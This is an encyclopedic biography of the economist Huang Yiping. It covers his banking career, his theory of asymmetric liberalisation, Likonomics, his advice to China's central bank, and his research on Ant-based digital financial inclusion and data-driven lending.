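# Huang Yiping: Economist, Central Bank Adviser and Scholar of Digital Finance

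## Education, banking career and early work on China's market reforms, 1984–2013

Huang Yiping (黄益平, born 1964) is a Chinese economist who works on macroeconomics, financial policy and digital finance. As of 2026, he is dean of the National School of Development (NSD), Peking University's economics and policy school, and director of the university's Institute of Digital Finance. He also sits on the Monetary Policy Committee of the People's Bank of China, the central bank, and in April 2026 he joined the Group of Thirty, an international think tank on finance. Before taking these posts, he worked on Chinese farm policy and spent about eleven years at two foreign banks. The theory of Chinese growth he published in 2010 draws on both experiences.

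### From farm policy to banking

Huang received his first degree, in agriculture, from Zhejiang Agricultural University (now part of Zhejiang University) in 1984. Some online biographies name Zhejiang A&F University, a different institution, but his university CV, *黄益平*, from the NSD's business school, BIMBA, lists Zhejiang Agricultural University and is more reliable. He received a master's in economics from Renmin University of China in Beijing in 1987.

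That July he joined the Research Center for Rural Development, which advised the State Council, China's cabinet, and worked there as an assistant researcher until February 1990. The centre was headed by Du Runsheng, a central figure in the rural reforms of the 1980s. The NSD's *纪念杜润生学术研讨会* (2016), the notice for a seminar in Du's memory, lists Huang, Justin Yifu Lin and Zhou Qiren among the professors Du personally guided and whose thinking he deeply influenced. Huang's own articles from those years deal largely with farm policy and prices. One, from 1989, concerns the dual-track price of fertiliser, under which the same product had both a planned price and a market price. Twenty years later he returned to the gap between controlled and free prices, on a much larger scale.

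In 1990 he moved to Canberra for a doctorate at the Australian National University (ANU). An earlier CV, the NSD's *黄益平教授简历* (2009), lists his thesis as *Government intervention and agricultural performance in China* and says it won the Australian agricultural economics society's prize for the best doctoral thesis in 1994. He stayed on as research fellow and then senior lecturer until April 2000, and from 1996 to 1998 directed the university's China economy programme, which he had helped to set up, according to ANU's *Professor Yiping Huang*. He also held a visiting chair at Columbia Business School. The current CV gives two dates for it, 1997–1998 and August 1998–July 1999; the second is more likely, since the 2009 CV also has 1998–1999. Since July 2007 he has held an adjunct chair in the Chinese economy, named after the mining company Rio Tinto, at ANU's Crawford School of Public Policy.

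Huang's work in Australia led to two books. In *Agricultural Reform in China* (1998), he starts from the observation that returning farming to households in the early 1980s succeeded, but the attempt to build a single national market for farm goods ran into trouble later in the decade and in the 1990s. He compared the government's policy options using a computable general equilibrium model, which solves for prices and quantities in all markets at once and so can trace how a change in, say, grain tariffs affects the rest of the economy. Huang concluded that China should continue market reform and expose its farmers to international competition.

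The second book, *China's Last Steps Across the River* (2001), is about state enterprises and banks. Its title refers to the reformers' saying about crossing the river by feeling the stones, and presents these two sectors as the last stage of reform. Huang and the ANU economist Ron Duncan had already studied which state firms lost money and whether competition had reduced their profits. In a 2000 chapter with Ligang Song, Huang treated enterprise and bank reform as conditions for opening the capital account, which means letting money move freely in and out of the country.

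Huang worked at Citigroup from May 2000 to February 2009 as a managing director and as chief economist for Greater China and for the Asia-Pacific region. He kept publishing, writing with John Bonin about the bad loans of Chinese banks and with Ross Garnaut about whether growth built on heavy investment could last. By October 2009 he was a professor at Peking University. From January 2010 to July 2011 he was also chief economist of Caixin, a Chinese financial media group. He became Barclays' chief economist for emerging Asia in 2011 and left in mid-2013.

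### Asymmetric liberalisation

When he returned to academic work, Huang studied what he called the China puzzle. China's growth had been speeding up while the outlook for growth got worse, and Premier Wen Jiabao had warned for years that the pattern could not last. In *Dissecting the China Puzzle*, Huang (2010) attributed both trends to the uneven way China had freed its markets, which he called asymmetric liberalisation.

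Reform had left the market to set the prices of more than 95% of products by 2010, but the state still controlled the markets for four inputs (labour, capital, land and energy) and mostly held their prices down. *Causes and Remedies of China's External Imbalances* (Huang and Tao, 2010) examines each in turn. Household registration, or hukou, tied welfare benefits to a person's place of origin, so urban employers of rural migrants often paid no social contributions, which would have added some 35–40% to payroll. The central bank capped deposit rates and set a floor under lending rates, and the state pressed banks on who should get credit. Local governments competing for factories provided industrial land for fees averaging 16% of auction prices. When crude oil neared $150 a barrel in 2008, the equivalent domestic price was around $80. Polluters also did not pay in full for the damage they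 caused, which Huang counts as a fifth underpriced input.

A firm that pays less than the market price for workers, loans and land receives a subsidy, although no money leaves the treasury. Its profits rise, so it invests more, and it can undersell competitors abroad, so it exports more. Households supply the labour and much of the savings, so the same low prices act as a tax on them. Their income lags behind output, they consume less than they otherwise would, and more of what the factories make has to be sold abroad. The low prices therefore cause both fast growth and weak consumption, which Huang described as two sides of the same coin in *China's asymmetric market liberalization*.

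Huang knew of a precedent from his years in rural research. Under central planning, the state had bought farm produce below its market price to feed profits into urban industry. To enforce this, it abolished free markets, then collectivised the farms, then used household registration to stop farmers from leaving. The old system failed because factories had no market to guide what they made and nobody had much reason to work hard. After 1978, the free half of the economy solved both problems, while the controlled half kept supplying cheap inputs. This seems the most useful part of the theory, since it explains why holding down input prices could fail in one period and accompany very rapid growth in the next.

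### How large was the subsidy?

Huang first estimated the distortions for 2008 alone, at 2.1 trillion yuan, or about 7% of GDP. He and Kunyu Tao, also at Peking University, then extended the estimates to the whole decade.

For each input, they took the gap between the actual price and a rough estimate of the market price, and multiplied it by the quantity used.

- For labour, they assumed that migrants would earn 25% less than urban workers in a fair market, because of differences in skill. The actual gap widened from about 30% in 2000 to 50% in 2008, while the number of migrants grew from 88 million to 140 million.
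- For capital, they borrowed from World Bank research the idea that controls lowered interest rates by some 2 percentage points in 2008, scaled that figure for other years with an index of financial controls, and multiplied it by total bank deposits.
- For land, they compared negotiated with market prices, about 640,000 against 3.2 million yuan a hectare in 2007.
- For energy, they compared Chinese petrol prices with those in New York harbour.
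- For the environment, they started from an official estimate of damage at about 3% of GDP in 2004 and adjusted it for changes in emissions.

The results for selected years appear below as a percentage of GDP, alongside the current account surplus, which is roughly what China earned abroad minus what it spent there. The figures for 2009 are preliminary.

| | 2000 | 2004 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
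|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Capital | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Land | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Energy | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Environment | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| All distortions | 8.5 | 9.5 | 12.2 | 12.0 | 10.6 | 9.6 |
| Current account surplus | 1.7 | 3.5 | 9.0 | 10.8 | 9.6 | 5.8 |

The two bottom rows rise and fall at about the same time, but Huang and Tao overstate the fit when they describe it as almost perfect. The distortions already stood at 8.5% of GDP in 2000, when the surplus was tiny, and between 2004 and 2006 they grew by less than 3 percentage points while the surplus grew by 5.5. Huang and Tao concede that with ten yearly observations they could not test for correlation, let alone causation.

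The levels are even less reliable. For 2008 the joint paper estimates 10.6% of GDP, whereas Huang alone had estimated 7%. Land prices were available only for 2003–2007, so the paper uses assumed figures for the other years. Its market price for land also reflects a housing boom that has little to do with the value of a factory site. The labour figures account for much of the increase, and Huang left them out of his chart in a VoxEU column of the same year, *What caused China's current-account surplus?*, because other economists often challenged them. He maintained that the remaining distortions in capital, land and energy still tracked the surplus. In the table, those three together rose from 4.6% of GDP in 2004 to 6.7% in 2006. The direction and timing fit, but the rise is small for explaining so large a surplus. The published version of the joint paper, *Factor Market Distortion and the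 Current Account Surplus in China*, claims less, offering "rough estimates" in its abstract that provide "some explanations".

### The currency as a rival explanation

In 2010 the public debate mostly blamed China's trade surplus on the exchange rate. In this view, China kept the renminbi artificially weak, which made its exports cheap for foreigners and imports expensive at home. American politicians wanted a sharp revaluation.

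Huang and Tao replied persuasively that the surplus had surged between mid-2005 and mid-2008 even as the renminbi rose by about 20% on average against trading partners' currencies, after adjusting for inflation. They also pointed out that Morris Goldstein and Nicholas Lardy, who had made the best-known estimates of undervaluation, worked backwards from the surplus to the exchange rate, so their estimates could not show that the exchange rate caused the surplus. A study of 170 countries by Menzie Chinn and Shang-Jin Wei had found no robust link between a flexible currency and faster correction of external imbalances.

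Yet the same paper greatly weakens the point about timing. The two authors write that the renminbi's rise was probably far too small relative to the growth of Chinese productivity. If so, Chinese goods could have become more competitive even as the currency rose, and the exchange-rate explanation remains viable. Their numbers also cannot show which account is right, because the capital estimate does not measure undervaluation separately. Huang treats a cheap currency as one more underpriced input, so his theory includes the rival explanation more than it refutes it.

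His argument is stronger on policy. Since 2003 the government had cut tax rebates for exporters, let the currency rise and tightened controls on investment projects, yet the surplus kept growing until 2007. If capital is too cheap, firms will want to overinvest regardless of what planners approve. Huang therefore wanted currency appreciation to be part of a package that would primarily free the input markets and also pay more of state firms' dividends to the public. He and Tao thought the worst of the imbalance was probably over because distortions had peaked in 2006.

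### When financial repression helps

Capital made up more than a third of the estimated subsidy on average, and this part came from financial repression, meaning state control of interest rates and lending. Huang studied the effect of repression on growth with Xun Wang, who had built the index of financial controls used in the estimates above. In *Does Financial Repression Inhibit or Facilitate Economic Growth?*, Huang and Wang (2011) used Chinese data and found that repression could support growth at an early stage of development, but that the effect later turned negative.

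Huang explained the reasons with Ge Tingting, then a doctoral student at the NSD, in *Assessing China's Financial Reform* (2019). China had chosen to keep its state firms running while private firms grew up around them, and cheap credit served as a hidden subsidy to the state firms. State involvement also gave savers confidence in banks when supervision was weak. Huang and Ge call the positive side of financial repression the Stiglitz effect, after the economist Joseph Stiglitz, and think it matters most where markets and regulators are both immature. As a country grows richer, it depends more on innovation than on adding labour and capital, and lending to the wrong firms does more harm.

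China's history alone is weak evidence for such a turning point, because so much else changed there over the same decades, but a later cross-country paper by Huang, Gou Qin and Wang also supports it. The finding fairly clearly implies that the controls of asymmetric liberalisation had once been useful but no longer were, whereas the 2010 papers might suggest that they had been a mistake all along. The argument then becomes about when to remove them.

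### Likonomics

Li Keqiang became premier in March 2013. On 27 June Huang and two Barclays colleagues, Jian Chang and Joey Chew, published a report for the bank's clients, "What to expect from Likonomics?". They coined the word on the model of "Abenomics", the name for Japanese prime minister Shinzo Abe's programme. They believed Li was prepared to let growth slow, whereas Abe wanted to end deflation and restart growth. Huang's *'Likonomics' policies in China* set out three pillars: no stimulus, deleveraging and structural reform.

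The first was a reaction to the 4 trillion yuan package that Wen's government introduced in 2008 to counter the global crisis. By 2013 steel, cement and aluminium makers had far more capacity than they could use, and local governments had borrowed recklessly. Huang estimated the economy's potential growth at 6–8% a year and noted that the lowest rate the government would accept had already fallen from 8% to 7%.

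Deleveraging meant reining in debt. Huang (2013) reported in *What 'Likonomics' has to offer* that total credit had grown from $9 trillion, or 75% of GDP, in 2008 to $23 trillion, or 200% of GDP, by early 2013. It was still growing at more than 20% a year, while nominal GDP was growing at less than 10%. On 20 June the overnight interbank lending rate had jumped above 10%, compared with a normal level near 2%. Huang read the central bank's tolerance of the squeeze as a deliberate warning to lenders.

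The third pillar covered interest rates, input prices, land use, household registration and monopolies. In Huang's account, the new premier intended to finish the half of the reform that Huang had described as missing in his own papers.

Huang supported the programme but expected it to be painful. In a downside scenario that he called increasingly likely, China would go through a temporary "hard landing", with quarterly growth falling to 3% or below at some point within three years and then rebounding strongly. Growth instead rose at first, from 7.5% in mid-2013 to 7.8% in the third quarter, according to Wong (2013), in *Interpreting Li Keqiang's Strategies of Managing the Chinese Economy and Its Reform*. Over the three years that the scenario covered, official year-on-year growth declined gradually, without a crash or a rebound, and never came near 3%. The hard landing was not Huang's central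 forecast, but "increasingly likely" was still a strong way to describe it.

One explanation is that the government never stopped stimulating. The Chinese writer He Qinglian argued in *Likonomics scrapped* (2013), published within seven weeks of the Barclays report, that Beijing had kept its promise on paper while giving local governments the power to approve projects, which they rushed to build. Some 36 cities had approved urban transport schemes. The state-owned Agricultural Bank of China had agreed to lend 250 billion yuan in Shanghai, an eighth of the city's annual output, and the China Development Bank was signing agreements with one province after another. On this view, two of the three pillars had already fallen and the third would follow. Wong, an economist in Singapore, instead credited Li with resisting short-term stimulus during those months in favour of direct support for small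 firms, though he dismissed the label "Likonomics" as a "populist" journalists' term.

Huang answered the critics in December, in an interview with Gu and Lou (2013) in *Huang Yiping*. Huang said the year's measures aimed at "steady" growth, whereas the earlier policy had been to "guarantee" 8% growth by any means available. The leadership had also ruled out using fiscal and monetary policy to force faster growth. Huang's distinction between the aims is fair, and he had acknowledged in July that state spending on infrastructure was picking up, on a smaller scale than before. But a difference in aims does not answer He's complaint about loans and building sites.

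By then Huang no longer liked to use the term "Likonomics". He had become vice-dean of the NSD in October, and told Gu and Lou that he would never have used the term had he already been teaching at Peking University. Investment banks have to explain what a policy change means for the economy, and the market had wanted a new concept. Likonomics was neither one leader's idea nor a strict economic term. He now preferred "new reform economics", meaning the programme that the Communist Party's Central Committee had adopted in November, which promised markets a "decisive" role in allocating resources. It included reform of input prices, which Huang thought would end asymmetric liberalisation. He expected China to complete its market institutions by 2020.

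## Advising on economic policy: Peking University, the central bank and CF40

Huang's return to Peking University brought him closer to government. Less than two years after becoming vice-dean, he was advising the central bank, and he began a second term as an adviser in 2024. In both terms he applied his earlier argument about controlled markets to new problems, although some of his statements on inflation and stimulus are hard to reconcile.

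### The National School of Development

Huang became dean in January 2024, just over ten years after he became vice-dean. He succeeded Yao Yang, who studies political economy and China's growth. Yao served from November 2012 to January 2024, according to his NSD profile, and Huang's NSD CV from late January already lists Huang as dean. Yao had taken over from Zhou Qiren, according to 网易财经's *2013网易经济学家年会参会嘉宾 姚洋*.

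The school opened in 1994 as the China Center for Economic Research and took its present name in 2008. In a recruitment notice, 北京大学国家发展研究院's *2024年国家发展研究院/中国经济研究中心教师招聘启事* (2023), it ranks itself among the most important centres of research on the Chinese economy. This is self-promotion, but the government has repeatedly chosen advisers and officials from the school. Yi Gang, one of its founders, was governor of the central bank from 2018 to 2023. Zhou sat on the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC). When his term expired, another NSD professor, Song Guoqing, joined, as the People's Bank of China's *Membership of Monetary Policy Committee Adjusted* records, and Huang was the next from the school to do so.

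### What the Monetary Policy Committee can do

The MPC advises on monetary policy but does not set interest rates. The People's Bank of China's *Monetary Policy Committee* quotes Article 12 of the central bank law, which requires the bank to have such a committee but leaves its duties, membership and procedure to the State Council.

The monetary policy committee has fourteen members. The People's Bank of China's *Members* lists the bank's governor as chairman, nine other officials from the bank, the State Council, ministries and regulators, the head of the banking association and three outside economists. They meet every quarter, and the chairman or a third of the members can propose an extra meeting. A proposal becomes a formal recommendation if more than two-thirds of those present support it. When the People's Bank of China asks the State Council to approve decisions on interest rates,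 the exchange rate or the annual money supply, it attaches the recommendation or the minutes. In the United States, by contrast, the central bank's rate-setting committee sets interest rates itself.

The government amended the committee's rules in January 2024, two months before Huang's return. The new rules affirm the Communist Party's leadership over the committee and require it to report important matters to the Party's Central Committee as well as the State Council, according to the Global Times article *Chinese central bank's Monetary Policy Committee is reshuffled with new securities chief* (2024).

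The minutes record differing opinions, but the public sees only a short notice a few days after each meeting. The notice gives a collective view of the economy, some policy guidance and the names of those present, but no votes or individual opinions, so outsiders cannot tell what Huang recommended or whether he was in the minority. In its notice for the meeting of 4 July 2026, 中国人民银行 (2026) lists him as attending. The committee met again on 19 September, but press reports leave out the attendance list.

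### The first term: the currency, interest rates and debt

MarketPulse reported that the State Council appointed Huang and two other economists, Fan Gang and Bai Chong'en, in June 2015. His term ended in June 2018, when the government named three new academics.

Huang began advising the central bank shortly before a currency crisis. On 11 August 2015 the bank changed the way it set the renminbi's daily reference rate and let the currency fall by nearly 2% in a day. Investors moved money out of China, and the bank spent heavily from its foreign reserves to slow the decline and tightened its controls on outflows. Huang had worked for years on loosening such controls. He had written a 2011 paper on making the capital account convertible and a 2014 paper on how the renminbi could become a reserve currency, which foreigners would have to be able to buy, hold and sell with confidence. The crisis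 showed how hard it was to free the currency while savers expected it to fall. In an April 2021 Caixin column, he wrote that China should keep opening its financial system steadily and balance openness with stability.

Official policy on interest rates moved closer to Huang's position in October 2015, when the central bank abolished the ceiling on deposit rates, one of the controls behind the cheap capital in his 2010 estimates. Huang thought the reform was incomplete. The next year he published *Completing China's interest rate liberalization* with Tan Yuyan and Ji Yang, and another article on the "last step". Lifting a legal ceiling lets banks compete for deposits, but the central bank still needs a policy rate that reliably moves the rates banks charge. Borrowers who expect the state to rescue them also care little about the interest rate on a loan.

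The "last step" has taken a long time. In September 2026 the MPC added a call to reform how the central bank conducts monetary policy. In a CNR report on the meeting, the economist Dong Ximiao took this to mean shifting from controlling the quantity of money towards controlling its price.

Huang's research on debt concerned who received the loans. In *Zombie firms and the crowding-out of private investment in China* (2016), Tan, Huang and Wing Thye Woo described how zombie firms, which survive only because of cheap credit or other support, hold on to credit and other resources that healthier private firms could use. Huang also worked with Ji and others on how implicit government guarantees affect company debt. If banks believe the state backs some borrowers, a general squeeze on credit will hurt the others first. That makes deleveraging harder than the second pillar of Likonomics suggested.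 By 2022, Huang put the gap in real borrowing costs between private and state firms at 9 percentage points.

This also shaped his view of systemic risk, the danger that failures spread through the whole financial system. In 2017 he published an article on preventing it, and he returned to the subject after leaving the committee. In his Caixin columns he described Chinese finance as large, heavily controlled and weakly supervised, and wanted both further market reform and better regulation. In June 2021 he wrote that people habitually blamed a failed institution's staff, although the cause more often lay in the rules. In January 2023 he accepted making local governments responsible for financial stability as an emergency measure but doubted that it would work in the long run.

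He had a similar objection to using banks for social policy. During the pandemic the government pressed them to help small firms, and Huang argued in August 2020 that the budget, the state's policy banks or even the central bank should share the cost. Such lending is a hidden subsidy, like cheap credit for state firms, and it leaves the risk with the banks.

### A firm inflation target

Huang rejoined the MPC in March 2024, when Huang Haizhou of Tsinghua University also joined as an outside economist. Wang Yiming of the China Center for International Economic Exchanges held the third outside seat. By then the main problem was weak prices. Consumer prices rose only 0.2% in 2024 and did not rise in 2025.

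In July 2024 Huang proposed making consumer inflation of 2–3% a firm policy target. His column *中国特色的宏观经济政策框架* (2024) combined this with open fiscal support for consumption. He wanted the central government and central bank to take main responsibility for managing the economy and to pay more attention to people's expectations. He also wanted "counter-cyclical" policy, which responds to the current downturn, to come before "cross-cyclical" policy, which spreads support over a longer period and so tends to hold some of it back.

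He explained the danger of low inflation more fully in a *Securities Times* interview in June 2026. If shoppers come to see any price increase as abnormal, firms cannot raise prices, so they put off investment, hiring and pay rises. This weakens household incomes and makes shoppers even less willing to pay more. Huang cited the Japanese economist Tsutomu Watanabe's observation that Japanese shoppers began to accept higher prices after early 2022, when energy costs rose. He thought the oil shock of 2026 might give China a similar opportunity, although only rising incomes could sustain the change.

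The official targets for consumer inflation were about 3% for 2024 and about 2% for both 2025 and 2026. All of them fall within Huang's range, so his proposal differed mainly in making the target firm. The government had long treated its target as a limit on inflation, whereas a firm target would oblige it to act when inflation was too low. Reducing the target for 2025, after inflation had fallen almost 3 percentage points short of the previous one, was closer to loosening the target than to making it binding, even though the new figure matched the bottom of Huang's range.

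There is more agreement on consumption, but little reason to credit Huang, because the government announced an expanded subsidy for trading in old cars and appliances a few days before his column appeared. In 2025 the central bank created a 500 billion yuan lending facility for consumer services and elderly care, according to its fourth-quarter monetary policy report. The money goes through banks to the businesses that supply these services and does not directly raise household income.

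Huang has not always sounded so worried about prices. Newsquawk's *PBoC advisor Huang Yiping says a rate cut could still be on* reports him saying of the 2026 outlook that inflation below 2% was not a big concern. A short news item may omit qualifications, but the remark fits poorly with a firm 2–3% target, which would require action if inflation were below 2%.

### Strong supply, weak demand

By 2026 Huang was arguing against general stimulus. He told the *Securities Times* that China's main problem was strong supply and weak demand (供强需弱), meaning the economy could produce more than its households and firms would buy. If the government expanded spending and credit across the board, much of the money would probably go into infrastructure, as usual. That would support growth for a while but add to supply, worsening the imbalance.

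The imbalance, which Huang had traced in 2010 to asymmetric liberalisation, was more than twenty years old. Exports had kept it from becoming a serious domestic problem, but China was now so large that its exports affected jobs and industries in other countries, which were less willing to take them. He had made the same point in October 2025, when MNI's *Policy To Be Supportive, Consumption Key To Growth* reported that he expected policy to stay supportive but not overly expansionary, partly because central government debt was rising.

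Huang's remedy was to raise household incomes and confidence. Households were saving about 35% of their income, and he suggested putting revenue from land sales into social security funds so that people would feel less need to save. He also supported a proposal by Wei Xiong, an economist at Princeton, to judge local officials partly on household consumption. Officials judged mainly on GDP have good reason to prefer construction projects, which add to GDP the same year, over social spending, which takes years to affect consumption.

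One of his examples involves the household registration system. Huang's team built an index of the brands people buy online and found the strongest purchasing power in smaller cities, not in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou or Shenzhen. He linked this to the large share of migrant workers in the biggest cities, who earn less and have weaker social protection. The finding is suggestive, but the index leaves out rent and most services, on which people in big cities spend heavily.

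Huang's case against general stimulus is incomplete. He pointed out that pressure on growth had persisted since 2010 despite repeated efforts to support it, and concluded that the causes were largely structural. He acknowledged that some economists concluded instead that the support had been too small, and the slow growth is consistent with both explanations. His objection also applies more to how the money is spent than to the amount, because a large payment to households would also be a general expansion but would not go into building another factory or railway. He also said that income and confidence change slowly, which leaves open what the government should do if prices stay weak in the meantime.

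His emphasis had also changed by 2026, when he considered consumption a more urgent task than investment. In January 2023 he had proposed making investment the focus of that year's policy, provided that more of it went to new sources of growth. He saw investment then as a way to connect short-term support with a long-term change in the growth model.

Official language overlaps with Huang's. The July 2026 notice lists strong supply and weak demand first among the economy's problems. The *Securities Times* reported that in September the committee asked for stronger "counter-cyclical" adjustment and dropped the words "and cross-cyclical". This fits the order of priorities Huang had proposed two years earlier. It fits less well with what he had said in June, because analysts read the new wording as a sign of more overall support for growth. Growth had slowed from 5% in 2025 to 4.6% in the first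 three quarters of 2026, according to the central bank report republished as 中金在线's *2026年第三季度中国货币政策执行报告* (2026). The slowdown is a simpler explanation for the change than one adviser's column.

### CF40 and the Jingshan Report

Huang also works through the China Finance 40 Forum (CF40), a think tank that brings together officials, bankers and academics. He has been a member since April 2008, according to BIMBA, and later chaired its academic committee. A World Economic Forum profile written after October 2018, while he was still deputy dean, lists him as chair, as does his NSD CV of January 2024. The school's profile from April 2024 lists him only as a member, which suggests that he gave up the chair at about the time he rejoined the MPC.

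In 2018 he co-wrote CF40's Jingshan Report, *The Second Half of China's Financial Opening* (中国金融开放的下半场). It called for wider access for foreign financial firms, a more flexible exchange rate and freer movement of capital, all of which Huang had long supported.

The government adopted the first part most fully. In 2020 it removed the limits on foreign ownership of life insurers and of securities, fund and futures companies. But Yi Gang had announced this plan in April 2018, so the decision probably did not depend on the report. Change in the other two areas has been slower. China still controls many capital flows, and in September 2026 the MPC again called for a "basically stable" exchange rate and warned against herd behaviour in the currency market.

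The authors' backgrounds make influence still harder to trace. Zhu Jun and Xu Zhong were central bank officials, Guan Tao had worked at the foreign exchange regulator, and Zhu Min had been a deputy managing director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A report by such a group may shape policy, but it may equally state publicly what officials already think.

### The IMF and the Group of Thirty

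Huang took on his first international advisory role of this kind soon after his first MPC term. He served on the IMF's External Advisory Group on Surveillance from October 2018 to 2021, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Yiping Huang*. Surveillance is the IMF's regular review of its members' economies and policies. It covers exchange rates and external imbalances, the subjects of his 2010 papers.

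The Group of Thirty invited him to join in April 2026. Its members are mostly current and former central bankers, senior financiers and academic economists. Huang has worked in finance and academia and advised China's central bank.

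## The Institute of Digital Finance and its research on lending by technology companies

For most of his career Huang had studied how state control of banks steered credit away from small private firms. From 2015 he also studied the technology companies that had begun lending to those firms, working at a new research centre at Peking University. The payments group Ant helped to found the centre and supplied it with data.

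### A centre for internet finance

In Huang's short history of the field, given in Asia Pathways' *About Huang Yiping*, digital finance began at the end of 2004, when Alipay, the payment service of the e-commerce company Alibaba, came online. Growth was undramatic until 2013, when Alipay users started moving money into Yu'ebao, an online money market fund. The central bank still capped deposit rates, a control Huang had criticised in 2010, and Yu'ebao let ordinary savers avoid the cap. Peer-to-peer platforms, which match individual savers with borrowers, multiplied in 2014, and online lending to merchants and consumers grew in 2015, according to the institute's index report of December 2015. The report's index of internet finance rose from 100 in January 2014 to 316 in September 2015.

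The centre opened on 6 June 2015 as the Institute of Internet Finance (Institute of Digital Finance, Peking University, *Peking University's Institute of Internet Finance is Formally Established*, 2017). The university's leadership approved it on 13 October, so later accounts date it from October. By December 2016 it was publishing under its present name, the Institute of Digital Finance (IDF).

The institute had three founders: the university's Institute of Social Science Survey, the Shanghai Finance Institute (a sister body of CF40) and Ant. Each had a seat on the governing council, and Ant's went to its chief strategy officer, Chen Long. Ant also provided office space where researchers could work on a random sample of its anonymised records. Public money came later, through a major grant from the National Social Science Fund for 2018–2022.

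As founding director, Huang set the institute three tasks: to assess how different internet finance companies worked, to build indices of the industry, and to study what it meant for macroeconomic policy. Most of the researchers came from the NSD, which now houses the institute. They also advised on the regulation of peer-to-peer lending. The institute has held a closed seminar with the IMF every year since 2018.

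### How the inclusion index works

The institute's most widely used product is an index of digital financial inclusion, which measures how far digital services bring affordable finance to people and places that banks serve poorly. Huang advises the project, and Guo Feng (郭峰) of Shanghai University of Finance and Economics is its first author. The edition by 郭, 王 and colleagues (2024), *北京大学数字普惠金融指数（2011-2023 年）*, covers 31 provinces, 337 cities and about 2,800 counties. The team provides the data for free, and more than a thousand papers have used it.

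All 33 indicators come from Ant. They fall into three groups:

- Breadth covers the number of Alipay accounts per 10,000 people and the bank cards linked to them.
- Depth covers the use of payments, money market funds, loans, insurance, investments and credit scores.
- Digitisation covers convenience and cost, such as the share of payments made by phone and the interest rates on small loans.

The team first puts each indicator on a common scale:

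score = 100 × (log x − log low) ÷ (log high − log low)

Here x is a region's value, and "low" and "high" are the 5th and 95th percentiles across regions in 2011 (2014 for counties). For interest rates, where lower is better, "low" is the 95th percentile and "high" is the 5th. A region can score far above 100 in later years, and each additional 100 points on an indicator means its value has been multiplied by the same factor.

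The team then combined the scores using weights. Within each service, an indicator counts for more if it varies more between regions. The team weighted the three groups by judgement, rating breadth as twice as important as depth and three times as important as digitisation, which gives weights of 54.0%, 29.7% and 16.3%. In 2023 Shanghai scored 466.5 for breadth, 485.4 for depth and 476.9 for digitisation, so its total was 0.540 × 466.5 + 0.297 × 485.4 + 0.163 × 476.9, or about 473.8, the highest of any province.

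### What the index shows about regional gaps

Guo and colleagues report that poorer regions caught up quickly and then more slowly. The spread between provinces, measured by the standard deviation of the logarithm of the index, fell from 0.44 in 2011 to 0.08 in 2017. In 2011, 206 cities scored less than 60% of the leading city's total, and by 2023 none did. The remaining gap is largest in depth, where the top province scores 1.6 times as high as the bottom one, compared with 1.3 times for breadth. Accounts spread west faster than the use of loans, insurance and investments.

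Part of this convergence comes from the arithmetic. If use grew at the same rate everywhere, every region would gain the same number of points, and the percentage differences between their scores would shrink even though the real gap had not changed. In points, the distance between the highest and lowest provinces grew from 64 in 2011 to 123 in 2023. Those two years are not fully comparable, because the team trimmed extreme values in 2011 and added new services later, but lower-scoring provinces probably caught up less than the published measure suggests. Because of the same arithmetic, the report's figure for the median province, which scored 11.4 times as high in 2023 as in 2011, is little guide to how much use had grown.

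Relying on one company creates other problems. Ant had slightly more than half of China's mobile payments market in 2020, so the index misses much of what people did through Tencent's WeChat Pay or their own banks. Many depth indicators count customers per 10,000 Alipay users, which leaves out people without an account, the group a study of inclusion most needs to find. Changes in Ant's business also affect the results. Depth declined in 2022, which the team attributes partly to a regulatory clean-up of the business. A household that moved its savings from Ant to a bank's app would look less included.

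The same difficulty affects a finding the 2024 report emphasises, that digital finance spreads outward from Hangzhou. Scores decline with distance from the city, with an elasticity of −0.092, so a place 10% farther away scores about 0.9% lower. The report incorrectly gives this as 9.2% lower for each additional 1% of distance. Because Ant is based in Hangzhou, the data cannot separate the spread of digital finance from the spread of Ant's own business.

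The People's Bank of China's *中国普惠金融指标分析报告（2024-2025 年）* is a broader source. It combines 59 indicators and includes a survey of more than 150,000 people, carried out in April and May 2025, which can reach people who use no digital finance at all. The Ant data offer far more local detail and a yearly series going back to 2011, so they remain useful for comparing places, as long as researchers treat them as a record of activity on Alipay.

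### Data in place of collateral

Small firms often struggle to borrow because banks cannot easily tell which of them will repay. Banks therefore ask for collateral, usually property, which ties credit to house prices. Owners can borrow and spend more when prices rise, but credit shrinks when prices fall, which deepens the downturn. Economists call this the financial accelerator.

In *Data vs collateral*, a working paper for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues (2020) asked whether lending by big tech companies breaks the link between credit and collateral. They studied MYbank, Ant's online bank, which makes unsecured loans by algorithm. Applying takes three minutes, approval one second, and no employee is involved. The algorithm uses sales records and a "network score", which measures how central a firm is among Alipay users, based on its payments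 and social contacts.

The sample covers more than 2 million firms from January 2017 to April 2019. The researchers related each firm's monthly credit to its sales, its network score, local house prices and local GDP. Most of the firms borrowed only from MYbank, but about 47,000 also had secured bank loans and 120,000 had unsecured ones. These firms allowed the most informative test, which compares different types of credit used by the same borrower. The abstract describes 2 million firms that borrowed from both Ant and banks, which overstates the evidence for that comparison.

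The table gives the main results. An elasticity is the percentage change in credit that goes with a 1% change in the other variable.

| | MYbank credit | Unsecured bank credit | Secured bank credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median amount (yuan) | 6,900 | 60,000 | 300,000 |
| Elasticity to sales, simple comparison | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Elasticity to network score, simple comparison | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
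| Elasticity to house prices, simple comparison | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Elasticity to house prices, same borrowers | about 0 | 0.15 | 0.57 |

If house prices in a city fall by 10%, an elasticity of 0.57 means that secured bank credit falls by nearly 6%, so a typical loan of 300,000 yuan shrinks to about 282,500 yuan. The estimated elasticity for MYbank credit is −0.06, so the same fall in house prices would raise credit by 0.6%, or about 40 yuan on a typical loan of 6,900 yuan. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 2% to a rise of about 4%, so the effect is indistinguishable from zero.

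Because house prices might be rising where business is good and firms want to borrow more, the researchers isolated price changes that came from the supply of land and from mortgage rates. Secured bank credit still responded to these changes, but MYbank credit did not. The contrast with unsecured bank loans is weaker, and in the same-borrower test it is significant only at the 10% level.

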